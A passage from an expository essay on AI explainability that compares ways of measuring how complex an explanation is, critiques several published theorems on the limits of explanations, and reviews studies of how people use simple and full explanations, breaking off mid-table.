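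Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez define "effective complexity" as the smallest number of top-ranked features that, when held fixed, keep the expected error below a chosen limit while the others vary. Suppose the limit for the guard program is 2 percent. For an input where A is yes and B is no, fixing A is enough, because the answer then changes in only 1.6 percent of cases. For an input where B to G are all yes, all seven relevant features must stay fixed, because freeing any one changes the answer half the time. The explanation is therefore longest for the sixteen inputs where the program behaves unexpectedly, and a cap of three or four features would fail on exactly those inputs.

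### Description length

A count of parts ignores how much each part contains. The rule "refuse if the risk index exceeds 0.7" has a single condition, but the index may take a page to define. Description length avoids this problem by counting the bits needed to write everything in a fixed language, including definitions. At eight bits per character, the sentence "It depends on A, but if B to G are all yes, the answer is reversed" takes a little over 500 bits. The guard program's full table takes 1,024 bits, one for each answer, if the row order is fixed in advance. The table is only about twice as long as the sentence by this measure, although a person would have to read twenty pages to go through it.

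The length of a sentence also depends on how well someone worded it. Kolmogorov complexity removes this accident by taking the shortest description possible. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, defines it for a function *g* as

$$K(g)=\min\{\,|p| : U(p,x)=g(x)\text{ for every input }x\,\}$$

Here *U* is a universal computer, which can run any program, and |*p*| is the length of program *p* in bits. Rao and others use this quantity to prove limits on what short explanations can achieve.

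No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, someone could build it into a second program that goes through all strings of bits in order and prints the first one with a complexity above a billion bits. The second program would be much shorter than a billion bits, since it only has to contain the calculator and a few instructions. But it would be a description of the string it prints, so the string's complexity would have to be below a billion bits, which is a contradiction. In practice, a researcher who finds a short program for a string knows that the string's complexity is no greater than the program's length, but usually can't show that no shorter program exists.

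Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the language, though only up to a constant. A program written for one universal computer runs on another if you put an interpreter in front of it, so the two complexities of any function differ by at most a constant *c*, roughly the length of the interpreter. Rao calls this constant negligible for functions that are complex enough. That is reasonable for an image classifier with 50 million parameters, which takes 1.6 billion bits to store at 32 bits per parameter.

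Ignoring the constant *c* is much less reasonable for an explanation that a person could read. Two languages are guaranteed to agree on which of two explanations is simpler only if the explanations' complexities differ by more than 2*c*, where *c* is the length of the interpreter between the languages. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, this guarantee doesn't cover any pair of explanations that are both shorter than 20,000 bits, or about 2,500 characters. Most explanations written for people are shorter than that, so the choice of language could reverse their order.

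### Where the measures disagree

Rao equates Kolmogorov complexity with the least mental effort needed to understand a function. But it only counts the length of a program and ignores how long the program takes to run. Rule 30, a system studied by Stephen Wolfram, shows why this matters. It consists of a row of black and white cells that all change colour together, according to one rule (with black as 1 and white as 0):

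$$\text{new colour}=\text{left}\ \text{XOR}\ (\text{centre}\ \text{OR}\ \text{right})$$

Each cell's new colour depends on three cells one step earlier, five cells two steps earlier, and so on. Nobody has found a general shortcut, so a person working out one cell's colour after 1,000 steps from an arbitrary starting row would have to update a million cells. At one per second, this would take more than eleven days without a break.

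Hash functions show even more clearly that a short explanation can be hard to use. Cryptographers design them to scramble their input, so that changing one letter of a document changes about half the bits of the result. Suppose a bank approved a loan whenever the last bit of the application's hash was 0. That single rule, with a few pages of published specification, would explain every decision exactly and name the real cause, yet no applicant could use it to predict her own result without a computer. A regulator could still learn from it that the bank was ignoring income and debt. How easy an explanation is to use therefore depends on the question as well as the reader.

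The opposite can happen with a long list of familiar exceptions. A system might send every international payment for manual review unless it comes from one of the 27 European Union countries. Picking out 27 countries from about 195 takes roughly 110 bits, and the list has 27 parts. A payments clerk in Brussels already knows the list and only has to read "EU", while someone who doesn't know it has to look up each country. The clerk's knowledge works like a language with a single word for the list, so the constant that Rao calls negligible accounts for most of the difference between the two readers.

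Only a test with readers can reveal such differences. Researchers can measure how quickly and accurately people answer questions using an explanation, but the result applies only to similar readers and questions.

### How hard it is for a computer to find a short answer

An assessor may only need a computer to answer her questions about a model in a reasonable time, without having to follow the model step by step herself. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses this as a formal test of interpretability. It compares three classes of model with yes/no inputs: decision diagrams (which include decision trees), perceptrons (which add up weighted inputs and compare the sum with a threshold), and ordinary neural networks with several layers.

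Their questions are easiest to understand with the guard program. Suppose A is yes, B is no, and the machine starts.

- What is the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to reverse the answer? One, because changing A is enough.
- What is the shortest sufficient reason, meaning the smallest set of input values that guarantees this answer whatever the other inputs are? "A is yes and B is no".
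- Does a proposed set of values guarantee the answer? "A is yes" does not.
- If A stays at yes, how many combinations of the other inputs start the machine? 504 out of 512.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Shortest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Fast | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete |
| Check a proposed reason | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
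| Count combinations | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Fast" means that computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The other entries are classes of problems with no known fast method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They also believe Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete and #P-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

A perceptron's shortest sufficient reason is easy to find because each input supports or opposes the output by a fixed amount. An algorithm ranks the inputs by their support and takes them from the top until the output is guaranteed. In a decision tree, the path to a leaf always gives a sufficient reason, but a shorter one may exist that doesn't match any single path, and finding the shortest one is NP-complete. So someone may read an entire tree and still have no practical way to find the shortest reason for one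 of its decisions.

How hard a reason is to check matters more for safety. One counterexample refutes a claim that certain input values guarantee a safe output from a neural network, but confirming the claim may require searching all combinations of the remaining inputs.

Barceló and colleagues also found evidence that deeper networks are harder to explain. If weights have limited precision and a widely used but unproven assumption holds, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

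These results support the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks, though neither trees nor linear models are easier than the other on every question. The results describe the worst case in each class, so questions about a particular network may be much easier to answer than the table suggests. A tree with a million leaves still belongs to an "easy" class, although nobody could read it. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their notion of interpretability is the definitive one. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) has since applied the same approach to combinations of several models, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) to models that add up a separate function of each feature.

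### Is a simpler explanation more likely to be true?

Occam's razor, associated with the medieval philosopher William of Occam, is the principle that an explanation should assume no more things than it needs. Many people also think that the simpler of two explanations is more likely to be true. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* lists advantages that researchers have claimed for simplicity, including more accurate inference, better prediction and more efficient learning. If simpler explanations of AI systems were more likely to be true, an assessor could treat an explanation's shortness as evidence in its favour.

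Some defenders of the claim appeal to prior probability, the probability of a hypothesis before anyone has seen the evidence. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, quotes Newton's belief that nature is "pleased with simplicity". A modern version halves a hypothesis's prior probability for every extra bit in its description. Mathematics supports something like this, because the hypotheses in an infinite list can't all be equally probable, so their probabilities must eventually shrink. But they could eventually shrink even if the most probable hypothesis were fairly long.

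Newton's reason was about nature, whereas a trained network is an artefact whose developers gave it millions of adjustable numbers. A prior also matters most when evidence is scarce, and anyone who can run the network can collect more. "It depends on A" is about 400 bits shorter than the correct account of the guard program, so a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit would make it far more probable before any testing. A single query in which B to G are all yes would still refute it. Even someone who chose inputs at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding such a case within about 190 queries.

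Other defenders of simplicity argue that a complex hypothesis can overfit, meaning that it fits noise or accidents of the particular sample and then predicts new cases badly. A network's outputs usually contain no noise unless its developers have added randomness. If anyone can query the network at will, an assessor can also check for overfitting by testing a detailed explanation on as many new inputs as she likes. If the explanation keeps predicting correctly, its length is no reason to suspect overfitting.

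Overfitting is still a risk when only a few queries are practical, or when a method such as LIME fits many weights to a small sample. Testing can also miss exceptions. It takes about three billion random queries to have a 95 percent chance of finding an exception that affects one input in a billion, and people choosing test inputs may not think of some situations. Avoiding overfitting is a reason to expect better predictions, but not necessarily a true explanation. A straight line fitted to five noisy measurements may predict the next one better than a fitted curve, even if a curve produced the data.

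### Whether training favours simple functions

A better argument for the simpler explanation is that training may favour simple functions. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) presented evidence for this in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*. They studied small networks with seven yes/no inputs, for which there are 2<sup>128</sup> (about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>) possible functions. If random weights produced all these functions equally often, millions of random settings would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. Instead, some functions came up many times, and these tended to be ones that a compression program could describe briefly. Training starts from random weights, so it may well reach a simple function that fits the data before it reaches a complicated one.

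Despite this tendency, networks can learn complex functions when no simple one fits the data. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave 50,000 training pictures random labels from ten categories, and standard networks learned every label. Random labels can't be compressed, so describing what such a network had learned would take about 166,000 bits, even for someone who already had the pictures. Real training data are more regular, but they also contain exceptions that a large network can memorise.

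The simple function a network learns may also differ from the one an expert would expect. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles, so that a network could use either half to predict the label. The trained networks relied on the digits and ignored the vehicles. In the earlier chest X-ray example, the watermark is likewise a simpler cue than a shadow on the lung, so a preference for simplicity in training would make the watermark explanation more probable, even though a radiologist would probably find the shadow more natural.

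A function that compresses well can be unreadable, as Rule 30 shows. Training's bias toward simple functions is therefore some evidence that a short description exists, but weak evidence that a particular three-line rule is correct.

### How strongly people prefer simple explanations

People tend to favour simple explanations even when the probabilities are against them. Lombrozo asked students to explain the symptoms of an alien called Treda, who has sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease causes both symptoms, while two other diseases cause one each. When she didn't say how common the diseases were, 96 percent chose the single disease. This may have been good reasoning, since one disease is more likely than two if all three are equally common.

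In her second experiment, Lombrozo told 144 students how many aliens had each disease. Each student saw one of eight versions. In one version, 50 of the planet's 750 aliens had the single disease, while 268 and 280 had the other two. If the diseases are independent, about 100 aliens should have both of the other two, which makes the two-disease explanation twice as likely. About two thirds of the students who saw these numbers still chose the single disease. When the two-disease explanation was ten times as likely, 39 percent did.

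Across all versions, 71 percent chose the simpler explanation. The students responded to the numbers, but as a group they behaved as if the single disease had started out about four times as likely as the pair (95 percent confidence interval: 2.3 to 6). Most could do the calculation, since 69 percent solved a separate problem that required it.

Choosing the simple explanation also seemed to distort people's memory of the evidence. In a third experiment, 108 students watched slides of individual aliens instead of reading totals. When the pair of diseases was twice as likely as the single disease, students who chose the single disease later estimated that 19 percent of the population had it. Those who chose the pair estimated 8 percent, and the correct figure was about 7 percent. Lombrozo argues that the choice caused the overestimate, because the same error didn't appear when the single disease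 was about as likely as the pair or more likely.

The preference for a single disease mostly disappeared when people no longer had to calculate the probabilities. In a fourth experiment, Lombrozo told students how many aliens had each pair of diseases. When two diseases were one and a half times as likely as one, only 17 percent chose the single disease, compared with 61 percent at the same odds in the second experiment. Asking for the "most likely" explanation without giving these numbers reduced the share to 46 percent, which was not a statistically significant change.

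*Simplicity as a Cue to Probability* (Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, 2022) used similar stories with 233 US adults. Participants rated the simpler explanation as more probable in advance and as more likely to produce the symptoms. After the researchers adjusted for both judgments, the simpler explanation still scored about 27 points higher on a 100-point scale, both for how probable it was and for how satisfying it was. Simplicity had a smaller effect in a second study that supplied the probabilities.

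These experiments involved invented diseases and counted only causes, so the factor of four may not carry over to explanations of AI systems. The preference also depends on how causes and effects are arranged. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports that, among 544 adults, it was strongest when the causes had two independent effects, modest when they had one, and reversed under a third arrangement. Still, the results suggest that anyone who presents a short explanation to an assessor should state how often it fails, as a number, rather than leave her to work it out.

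Simplicity can be evidence that an explanation is true when training is likely to have produced a simple function, and it can improve predictions when the explanation has to cover inputs that nobody can test. In both cases, simplicity carries little weight if querying the system directly gives a different answer. Short explanations also help readers take them in faster, remember them better and pass them on more easily, but these benefits apply equally to false explanations.

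## What has been proved about the cost of simplicity

In 2019 Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that advanced AI systems would be unable to explain some of their decisions accurately, and that people would not understand some of the explanations that were accurate. Later researchers tried to turn this kind of claim into theorems. The argument has four premises:

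1. There is a limit to how long an explanation can be before a person can no longer use it.
2. The shortest complete description of a capable model's behaviour is longer than that.
3. Any explanation shorter than this description gives a different output from the model on at least one input.
4. The difference matters.

If all of these are true, every readable explanation of a capable model is wrong about something important.

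The limit on readers is plausible, but how strictly it applies depends on what the reader needs. Someone with one question could look up the answer in a very long explanation, just as people use a dictionary without reading all of it. But an assessor who has to rule out a dangerous entry anywhere in the explanation would have to check all of it.

The claim about capable models is harder to establish because a model's parameter file gives only an upper limit on the length of its shortest description. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang argue that the tasks of large AI systems are complex, since no program wrote good text before large language models existed. They call this a hypothesis and say that numerical computation cannot confirm it.

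### A short proof with a weak conclusion

If an explanation *g* has lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model *f*, the two must differ on at least one input. Rao calls this the complexity gap theorem. The Kolmogorov complexity *K* of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. If *f* and *g* gave the same output on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*, and *K*(*f*) could not be larger than *K*(*g*). Rao's version requires the gap to exceed a constant, but the proof works without one if both lengths are measured in the same programming language.

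The theorem implies only that a simpler explanation differs from the system on at least one input, however much simpler it is. Suppose a system answers "yes" to a single password of 1,000 random bits and "no" to everything else. Its shortest description almost certainly takes about 1,000 bits, because it has to contain the password. "The answer is always no" is much shorter and is wrong on one input out of 2<sup>1000</sup>. *The Explainability Trilemma*, the sequel to the post *Every Explanation Is a Simplification*, illustrates Rao's theorem with curves in which the simpler explanation disagrees with the model over a wider range of inputs. That may often happen, but the theorem doesn't imply it.

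The theorem also compares the explanation with the shortest description of the model's behaviour, which may be far shorter than the model itself. Suppose a developer trained a network with a million weights to imitate the guard program perfectly. The sentence "It depends on A, but if B to G are all yes, the answer is reversed" would be tiny compared with the network and still correct on all 1,024 inputs. So a model's size alone doesn't show that a short explanation of it is wrong.

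### How many bits an error saves

Shortening an explanation can force it to contain more errors. Rate-distortion theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon developed, describes this tradeoff for data in general. It gives the smallest number of bits that can describe something within a given amount of error.

If a yes/no table had 1,024 rows, like the guard program's, but coin tosses decided every answer, an exact description would take about 1,024 bits. An obvious way to shorten it is to list some answers and let the reader guess the rest. About half the guesses will be wrong, so listing 512 answers gives an error rate of about 25 percent across the whole table.

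A more efficient method divides the rows into groups of three and gives only the majority answer for each group. In a quarter of the groups, all three answers agree and the reader makes no mistakes. In the rest, the reader gets exactly one of the three wrong. The error rate is again about 25 percent, but the description takes only 342 bits.

Better methods exist, and Shannon's theory gives the limit that none of them can beat. For coin tosses, the number of bits needed per row is

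$$R(D)=1-h(D),\qquad h(D)=-D\log_2 D-(1-D)\log_2(1-D)$$

Here *D* is the error rate, up to 50 percent, and *h* is the binary entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a yes/no event with probability *D*. For the whole table, the numbers of bits are approximately:

| Error rate | List some answers, guess the rest | Best possible description |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 5% | 922 | 731 |
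| 10% | 819 | 544 |
| 25% | 512 | 193 |

The limit follows from a counting argument. There are 2<sup>1024</sup> possible tables. An explanation is right on at least 90 percent of a table's rows only if the two differ in at most 102 answers, which holds for no more than about 2<sup>480</sup> tables. Covering every table therefore requires at least 2<sup>544</sup> different explanations, and telling that many apart takes about 544 bits.

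Allowing the first few errors saves the most bits per error. Accepting an error rate of 1 percent, or about ten wrong answers, saves roughly 83 bits, about eight per error. This is because correcting an error requires specifying its row, and identifying one row among 1,024 takes ten bits. It takes slightly fewer bits per row when there are several, because their order doesn't matter. In a bigger table, locating each error takes more bits.

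Random tables are the hardest to shorten, so these figures are close to the most bits that a given level of accuracy can require. For the guard program, "It depends on A" takes only 120 bits at eight bits per character and is wrong on 1.6 percent of the inputs. A random table would need about 905 bits for the same error rate.

### Rao's stronger claims

Rao's paper goes well beyond the complexity gap theorem, but several of its stronger results fail or prove less than they seem to. One theorem in the November 2025 version concerns random yes/no functions with *n* inputs, whose truth tables have 2<sup>*n*</sup> rows. It states that, with very high probability, every explanation of up to about 2<sup>*n*</sup> − *n* bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the rows. For 1,024 rows, that would cover explanations of up to about 1,014 bits.

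A simple explanation shows that this can't be right. It lists the first 768 answers, then adds one bit for whichever answer is more common among the other 256. At most 128 of the 1,024 answers, or 12.5 percent, can then be wrong. The explanation takes 769 bits plus a short instruction for reading it, and the instruction's length is negligible for larger tables.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Rao correctly calculates that a given explanation has a chance of at most about 2<sup>−185</sup> of agreeing with a random table on three quarters of the rows. The proof then multiplies this by the number of explanations to bound the chance that any of them succeeds. But there could be as many as 2<sup>1015</sup> explanations, so the product is far above 1 and is not a useful bound. The method works for explanations of up to about 0.18 bits per row, close to the 0.19 that rate-distortion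 theory gives. Random functions are therefore hard to explain, as Rao says, but explanations must be wrong a quarter of the time only if they are much shorter than Rao claims.

Another theorem states that, beyond some length, each extra bit reduces the error by no more than the previous bit did. Rao takes this as support for the common practice of choosing the simplest explanation with an acceptable error. But the theorem is trivially true, because once an explanation is long enough to be exact, the error is zero and further bits cannot reduce it.

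Before that point, extra length may bring no benefit until the explanation is nearly complete. Suppose someone improves "It depends on A" by adding that the answer is reversed when B to F are all yes, but leaves out G. This corrects the sixteen wrong inputs but makes sixteen others wrong, those where G is no. Naming fewer than five of the six conditions increases the error. The error falls only when the sentence names all six, which brings it to zero.

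#### Smooth functions and local explanations

Many systems output a score instead of a yes or no. Rao considers scores that change by at most *L* per unit of distance between inputs. One way to explain such a system is to divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and write down one score for each. With *d* input variables and a permitted error of δ, this takes on the order of (*L*/δ)<sup>*d*</sup> cells. If *L*/δ is 10 and there are ten variables, the explanation needs about ten billion scores.

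But this only shows that an explanation of that length can be accurate enough, not that a shorter one can't. For example, a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs is smooth, and 1,001 numbers describe it exactly. Rao nevertheless cites the result as an indication that accurate explanations of credit decisions with many inputs must grow exponentially. A companion theorem, which sets a minimum error for every smooth function, is false because a constant score is smooth and one number explains it exactly.

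Rao also claims that local explanations avoid the exponential growth, and that within a distance *r* of one input their length grows only with the logarithm of *Lr*/δ. This is correct if the neighbourhood is so small that the score cannot change by more than δ, because a single number then covers all of it. For larger neighbourhoods, the proof again divides the space into cells and describes a program that finds the right cell and returns its score. The proof's estimate of the program's length includes the bits for *L*, *r* and δ but leaves out the stored scores, which make up most of the program.

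As a worst case, suppose the score has a small bump or dip, slightly larger than δ, at each point of a grid around the input, and a coin toss decides which. Any explanation accurate to within δ would reveal the result of every toss, so it would need about one bit per point. For a grid with ten input variables and ten points along each, that is about ten billion bits.

Narrowing the scope still shortens an explanation. With ten inputs, halving the radius reduces the number of cells by a factor of about 1,000. According to *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, people can trust a local explanation only if it stays close to the model across its whole region, and this should hold for most inputs the system receives. The paper proposes measuring how often the model and the explanation differ by more than a chosen tolerance.

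#### The regulatory trilemma

Rao's theorem about regulation probably has the widest implications. It states that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible explanation error. *The Explainability Trilemma* accepts this result and applies it to assurance cases.

The last step of the proof is that the error stops being negligible as the model becomes more complex than people can follow. Rao bases this on a lower limit for the largest error that an explanation of length *k* makes on any input:

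$$\varepsilon_f(k)\ge\min_{x,\;y\ne f(x)} d\big(f(x),y\big)$$

Here *d* is the distance between two outputs, so the right-hand side is the smallest possible mistake. It doesn't depend on the length of the model or the explanation. For yes/no outputs, the smallest possible mistake is one wrong answer, so the formula repeats the complexity gap theorem. For a score that can take any value, a mistake can be as small as you like, so the right-hand side is zero.

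Rao gives a more practical formula in which the error grows with the model's complexity. Its proof starts from the same limit, and the sign of an exponent changes between two steps.

A version of the trilemma holds if "unrestricted" includes systems whose answers are random. A table of random answers for twenty yes/no inputs has 1,048,576 rows, and by Shannon's formula an explanation of 10,000 bits, less than a page of text, would be wrong on about 44 percent of them. But nobody wants a system that answers at random, so a theorem about capable models has to take their performance into account.

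### Good performance can require a long explanation

Suzuki and Wang prove that four things cannot all be true at once: the system works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is readable, and the explanation is completely faithful. By "completely faithful" they mean that a computer could use the explanation to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. This is perfect fidelity, since the definition concerns the system's outputs and not their causes. They point out that the result also covers a system's inner workings if we count its internal states as part of the output.

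Let *x* be a question, *y* the right answer, and *Q*(*y*|*x*) the probability that the model gives this answer. The length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of the model's behaviour on *x* is ℓ. In binary, their inequality is

$$-\log_2 Q(y\mid x)+\ell+2\log_2(\ell+1)\;\ge\;C(y\mid x)+c$$

The first term measures how unlikely the right answer is under the model, so it is small when the model performs well. *C*(*y*|*x*), the length of the shortest program that produces the answer from the question, represents the complexity of the environment. The constant *c* is the same for every model.

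The inequality holds because a computer could use the explanation to compress the answer. It would calculate how probable each answer is and assign shorter codes to more probable answers. The code for *y* would take about −log<sub>2</sub> *Q*(*y*|*x*) bits. The explanation and the code are together enough to reproduce *y* from *x*, so their combined length cannot be less than that of the shortest program that does this. The logarithm of ℓ covers the few bits that mark where the explanation ends.

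The following example uses invented numbers and ignores the small terms. Suppose a user asks for a piece of software, the right answer is 10,000 characters long, and the shortest program that produces it from the request takes 40,000 bits. A weak model with a surprise of 35,000 bits could have a completely faithful explanation of 5,000 bits, or about 700 characters at seven bits each. For a stronger model with a surprise of 10,000 bits, the explanation needs at least 30,000 bits, or about 4,300 characters.

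The strong model's explanation would still be shorter than the software itself. This is true in general, because a program can always produce an answer by containing it, so *C*(*y*|*x*) can't be much larger than the answer's length. For a single yes/no decision, *C*(*y*|*x*) is about one bit at most, so the inequality barely constrains the explanation.

The same reasoning is more useful when one explanation must account for many decisions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bank has a million loan applications and knows the right decision for each. The shortest program that produces all the decisions from the applications takes 300,000 bits. If a model gives each right decision a probability of about 87 percent, the surprise is 0.2 bits per decision, or 200,000 bits in total. A complete explanation must then supply about 100,000 bits, or 14,000 characters. At 97 percent, the surprise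 falls to about 50,000 bits, and the explanation must supply about 250,000 bits, or roughly 36,000 characters, which fill about a dozen pages.

The theorem covers only explanations that reproduce the model's behaviour completely. A much shorter explanation might be right about almost all of that behaviour. Suzuki and Wang leave the question of how much shorter to future work.

But the inequality does apply to a surrogate if we treat it as a model in its own right. If the bank explained its better model with a surrogate of 50,000 bits, the surrogate's surprise would be at least 250,000 bits, five times the model's. Eshbaugh's linear surrogates showed a similar loss in experiments.

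Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. Someone has to choose those parts, because which ones matter can't be derived from a theorem about explanation length.

### Errors on inputs that seldom occur

Whether an explanation's errors matter depends partly on how often they come up. Worst-case error is the largest error on any possible input. Average error weights the error on each input by how often that input occurs in the operating distribution. As Rao notes, the average cannot exceed the worst case, so a bound on worst-case error also bounds the average, but an explanation with low average error can still be badly wrong on individual inputs.

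The two measures can differ greatly. "It depends on A" is wrong for one in 64 of the guard program's input combinations, those where B to G are all yes. But if each of these six inputs is yes one time in ten in the factory, independently of the others, this exception occurs with probability 0.1<sup>6</sup>, or once in a million uses. The worst-case error stays the same because the explanation is still completely wrong when the exception occurs.

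At 200 uses a day per machine, the exception would occur about once every fourteen years on one machine and once every five days across a manufacturer's 1,000 machines. If A is no in half of these cases, about once every ten days one of the manufacturer's machines would start when, according to the explanation, it would stay still. The same error rate could be acceptable to a workshop with one machine and unacceptable to the manufacturer.

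The one-in-a-million figure also depends on the inputs being independent. Suppose B to G are readings from six sensors with a shared power supply, and once in a thousand uses a fault makes all six read yes. The exception would then be at least a thousand times as frequent, but checking the sensors one at a time would not reveal this, because each could still read yes about one time in ten.

Some disagreements between an explanation and a model never occur in practice. *The Explainability Trilemma* gives the example of a model that classifies retinal scans and behaves strangely only for combinations of measurements that no eye could produce. A simpler explanation could be right about every real patient. If some inputs never occur, an explanation shorter than the model's shortest description can have an average error of zero. In a factory where B to G are never all yes, "It depends on A" is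 such an explanation. Rao claims that even the average error of a shorter explanation must be above zero, but the proof assumes that someone could restore the missing answers to the description without making it longer, and writing down the exception takes extra bits.

Another of Rao's results is more encouraging because it takes the operating distribution into account. Real inputs often occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs. For example, 1,000 measurements may vary together so closely that ten numbers nearly determine them all. The number of cells in the earlier recipe then grows with an exponent of 10 instead of 1,000. But if each of the ten numbers needs ten divisions, the recipe still produces about ten billion cells, and an explanation would be readable only if it described a pattern in them.

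### When the inputs change

A low average error is only reassuring while the operating distribution stays the same. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves how quickly this can change. The theorem compares the predictions that follow from an explanation with those of the true model. Suppose that on the original distribution their average errors differ by at most ε<sub>0</sub>, but in some region the explanation's error is higher by δ on average. If a proportion λ of the inputs now comes from that region and the rest come from the original distribution, then

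$$\text{extra error of the explanation}\ge\lambda\delta-\varepsilon_0$$

The proof only averages the extra error over the inputs. Inputs from the region contribute at least λδ to this average, and the others can reduce it by at most ε<sub>0</sub>.

Li's true model represents the real relationship in the data. To apply the theorem to an explanation of a system, we can treat the system's output as the truth and count an error of 1 each time the explanation disagrees with it. For the guard program in the factory, ε<sub>0</sub> is one in a million. The region is the set of inputs where B to G are all yes, and δ is 1 there. If the factory changes so that 1 percent of inputs come from this region and the other 99 percent follow the old distribution, λ is 0.01 and "It depends on A" is wrong about once in a hundred uses, 10,000 times as often as before.

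The theorem assumes that a region with systematic errors exists, but it doesn't give the probability that the inputs will move there. A new supplier or a faulty sensor might cause such a shift, or the factory might run for decades without one. Estimating the risk requires knowledge of the factory that is in neither the explanation nor the program.

Li responds to the problem by combining a set of explanations, which should be about equally accurate, into a final one. This may help if the explanations fail on different inputs, because a disagreement between them would serve as a warning. But the same theorem applies to the combined explanation. If it is still simpler than the shortest description of the system, it must also be wrong on some inputs, and enough of those inputs would expose the error.

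An adversary who chooses every input can shift the distribution deliberately, setting λ to 1 so that the explanation is always wrong, however rare the exception was before. Only a limit on the worst-case error protects against this. The adversary must first find the exception, but this may be much easier than its rarity in ordinary use suggests. In the factory, B to G are all yes once in a million uses, but someone who could set the inputs at random would find this combination after 64 attempts on average. They could then start the machine with A at no whenever they liked.

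The password system is an extreme example. "The answer is always no" would pass any realistic number of random tests, since each test has a one in 2<sup>1000</sup> chance of hitting the password. But the person who chose the password could make the explanation fail every time by entering it. Including the password in the explanation would add only 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, so a correct explanation would still be short enough to read. However, an assessor who can only query the system would have difficulty finding the password.

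## Understanding: what people can do with short and long explanations

Readers can't always use a correct explanation. For a safety assessment, a person understands a system to the extent that she can answer questions about it correctly. Researchers test whether people can predict the system's output on a new input (simulatability), say what would change the output, and notice when the system has made a mistake. People can feel informed without understanding a system in this sense. Psychologists have found, for example, that people often rate their understanding of a device lower after trying to explain how it works.

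The guard program shows how these abilities can differ. Someone who knows only "It depends on A" predicts the answer correctly on 98.4 percent of the input combinations. She also knows what happens if A changes, because changing A reverses the answer on every combination, including the sixteen exceptions. But she would say that changing B never matters, although it does on the 32 combinations where C to G are all yes, and she would make the same mistake about C, D, E, F and G. Of the 10,240 questions of the form "would the answer change if this one input changed?", she would get 192 wrong, or 1.9 percent. She would also wrongly say that the machine can never start while A is no.

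People can predict less accurately from an exact explanation than from a slightly wrong one. The full table of 1,024 answers contains no errors, but someone who misreads 3 percent of its entries would predict less accurately than someone who uses the four-word sentence. The table reader's mistakes could fall on any input, though, while the sentence is wrong only on the sixteen exceptions.

Only experiments with readers can measure these effects. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications on evaluating explanations and calls such experiments the gold standard for judging whether an explanation helps people. It adds that an explanation can be faithful to the system without seeming plausible to readers, or plausible without being faithful. When an explanation looks odd, a reader can't be sure whether the explanation is inaccurate or the system itself is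 flawed.

### Exact explanations and complete ones

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, questioned commercial designers' habit of keeping explanations as simple as possible. They built a music recommender that first chose artists by finding listeners with similar tastes, then had 100 decision trees vote on which of the artists' songs to recommend.

The researchers varied the explanations' soundness, meaning how truthfully each part described the recommender, and their completeness, meaning how much of the recommender they covered. This is different from the completeness of feature weights. Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs, read explanations on paper, and said after each song why they thought the system had chosen it.

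| Explanation | How it described the choice of songs | What else it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | A sample of the real trees | All 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty and an overview of the process | Three of the four highest scores for understanding |
| Medium on both | One tree fitted to imitate the 100 | Ten similar listeners and the certainty | Mostly among the lowest scores |
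| Sound but incomplete | A sample of the real trees | Five similar listeners | Among the lowest scores |
| Complete but unsound | A tree with a single question | Same as the first row | Second-highest average score, but the three lowest ratings for trust |

In the study by Kulesza and colleagues, the people with the fullest explanation did best, and only they could correctly describe how the system chose songs. The researchers had expected that explanation to overwhelm people and the medium one to work best. Completeness seemed to help more than soundness. People with complete explanations named an average of 5.5 features that the recommender used and 4.6 that it didn't, while the others named 4.3 and 6.3. Those who saw the real trees expressed more than twice as many doubts and unanswered questions as those who saw a simplified tree.

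The groups had only four or five members each, so these differences may be due to chance. The scoring may also have put the medium group at a disadvantage. A score was the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones, and the researchers marked as incorrect any statement that the system followed a single path through a decision tree. The medium explanation showed exactly one tree, so some people in that group may have scored badly because they believed what they read, which is a risk with any surrogate.

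Every participant received a full list of the features the recommender could use, but at some point they all assumed that it used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice.

### Which details take time

Some kinds of detail take much longer to read than others. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote sets of rules about which foods or medicines would suit various invented aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367, as most of the others had failed the practice questions. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether it would still be right if one fact about the alien changed.

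| Change | Extra time, food | Extra time, medicine |
|---|---|---|
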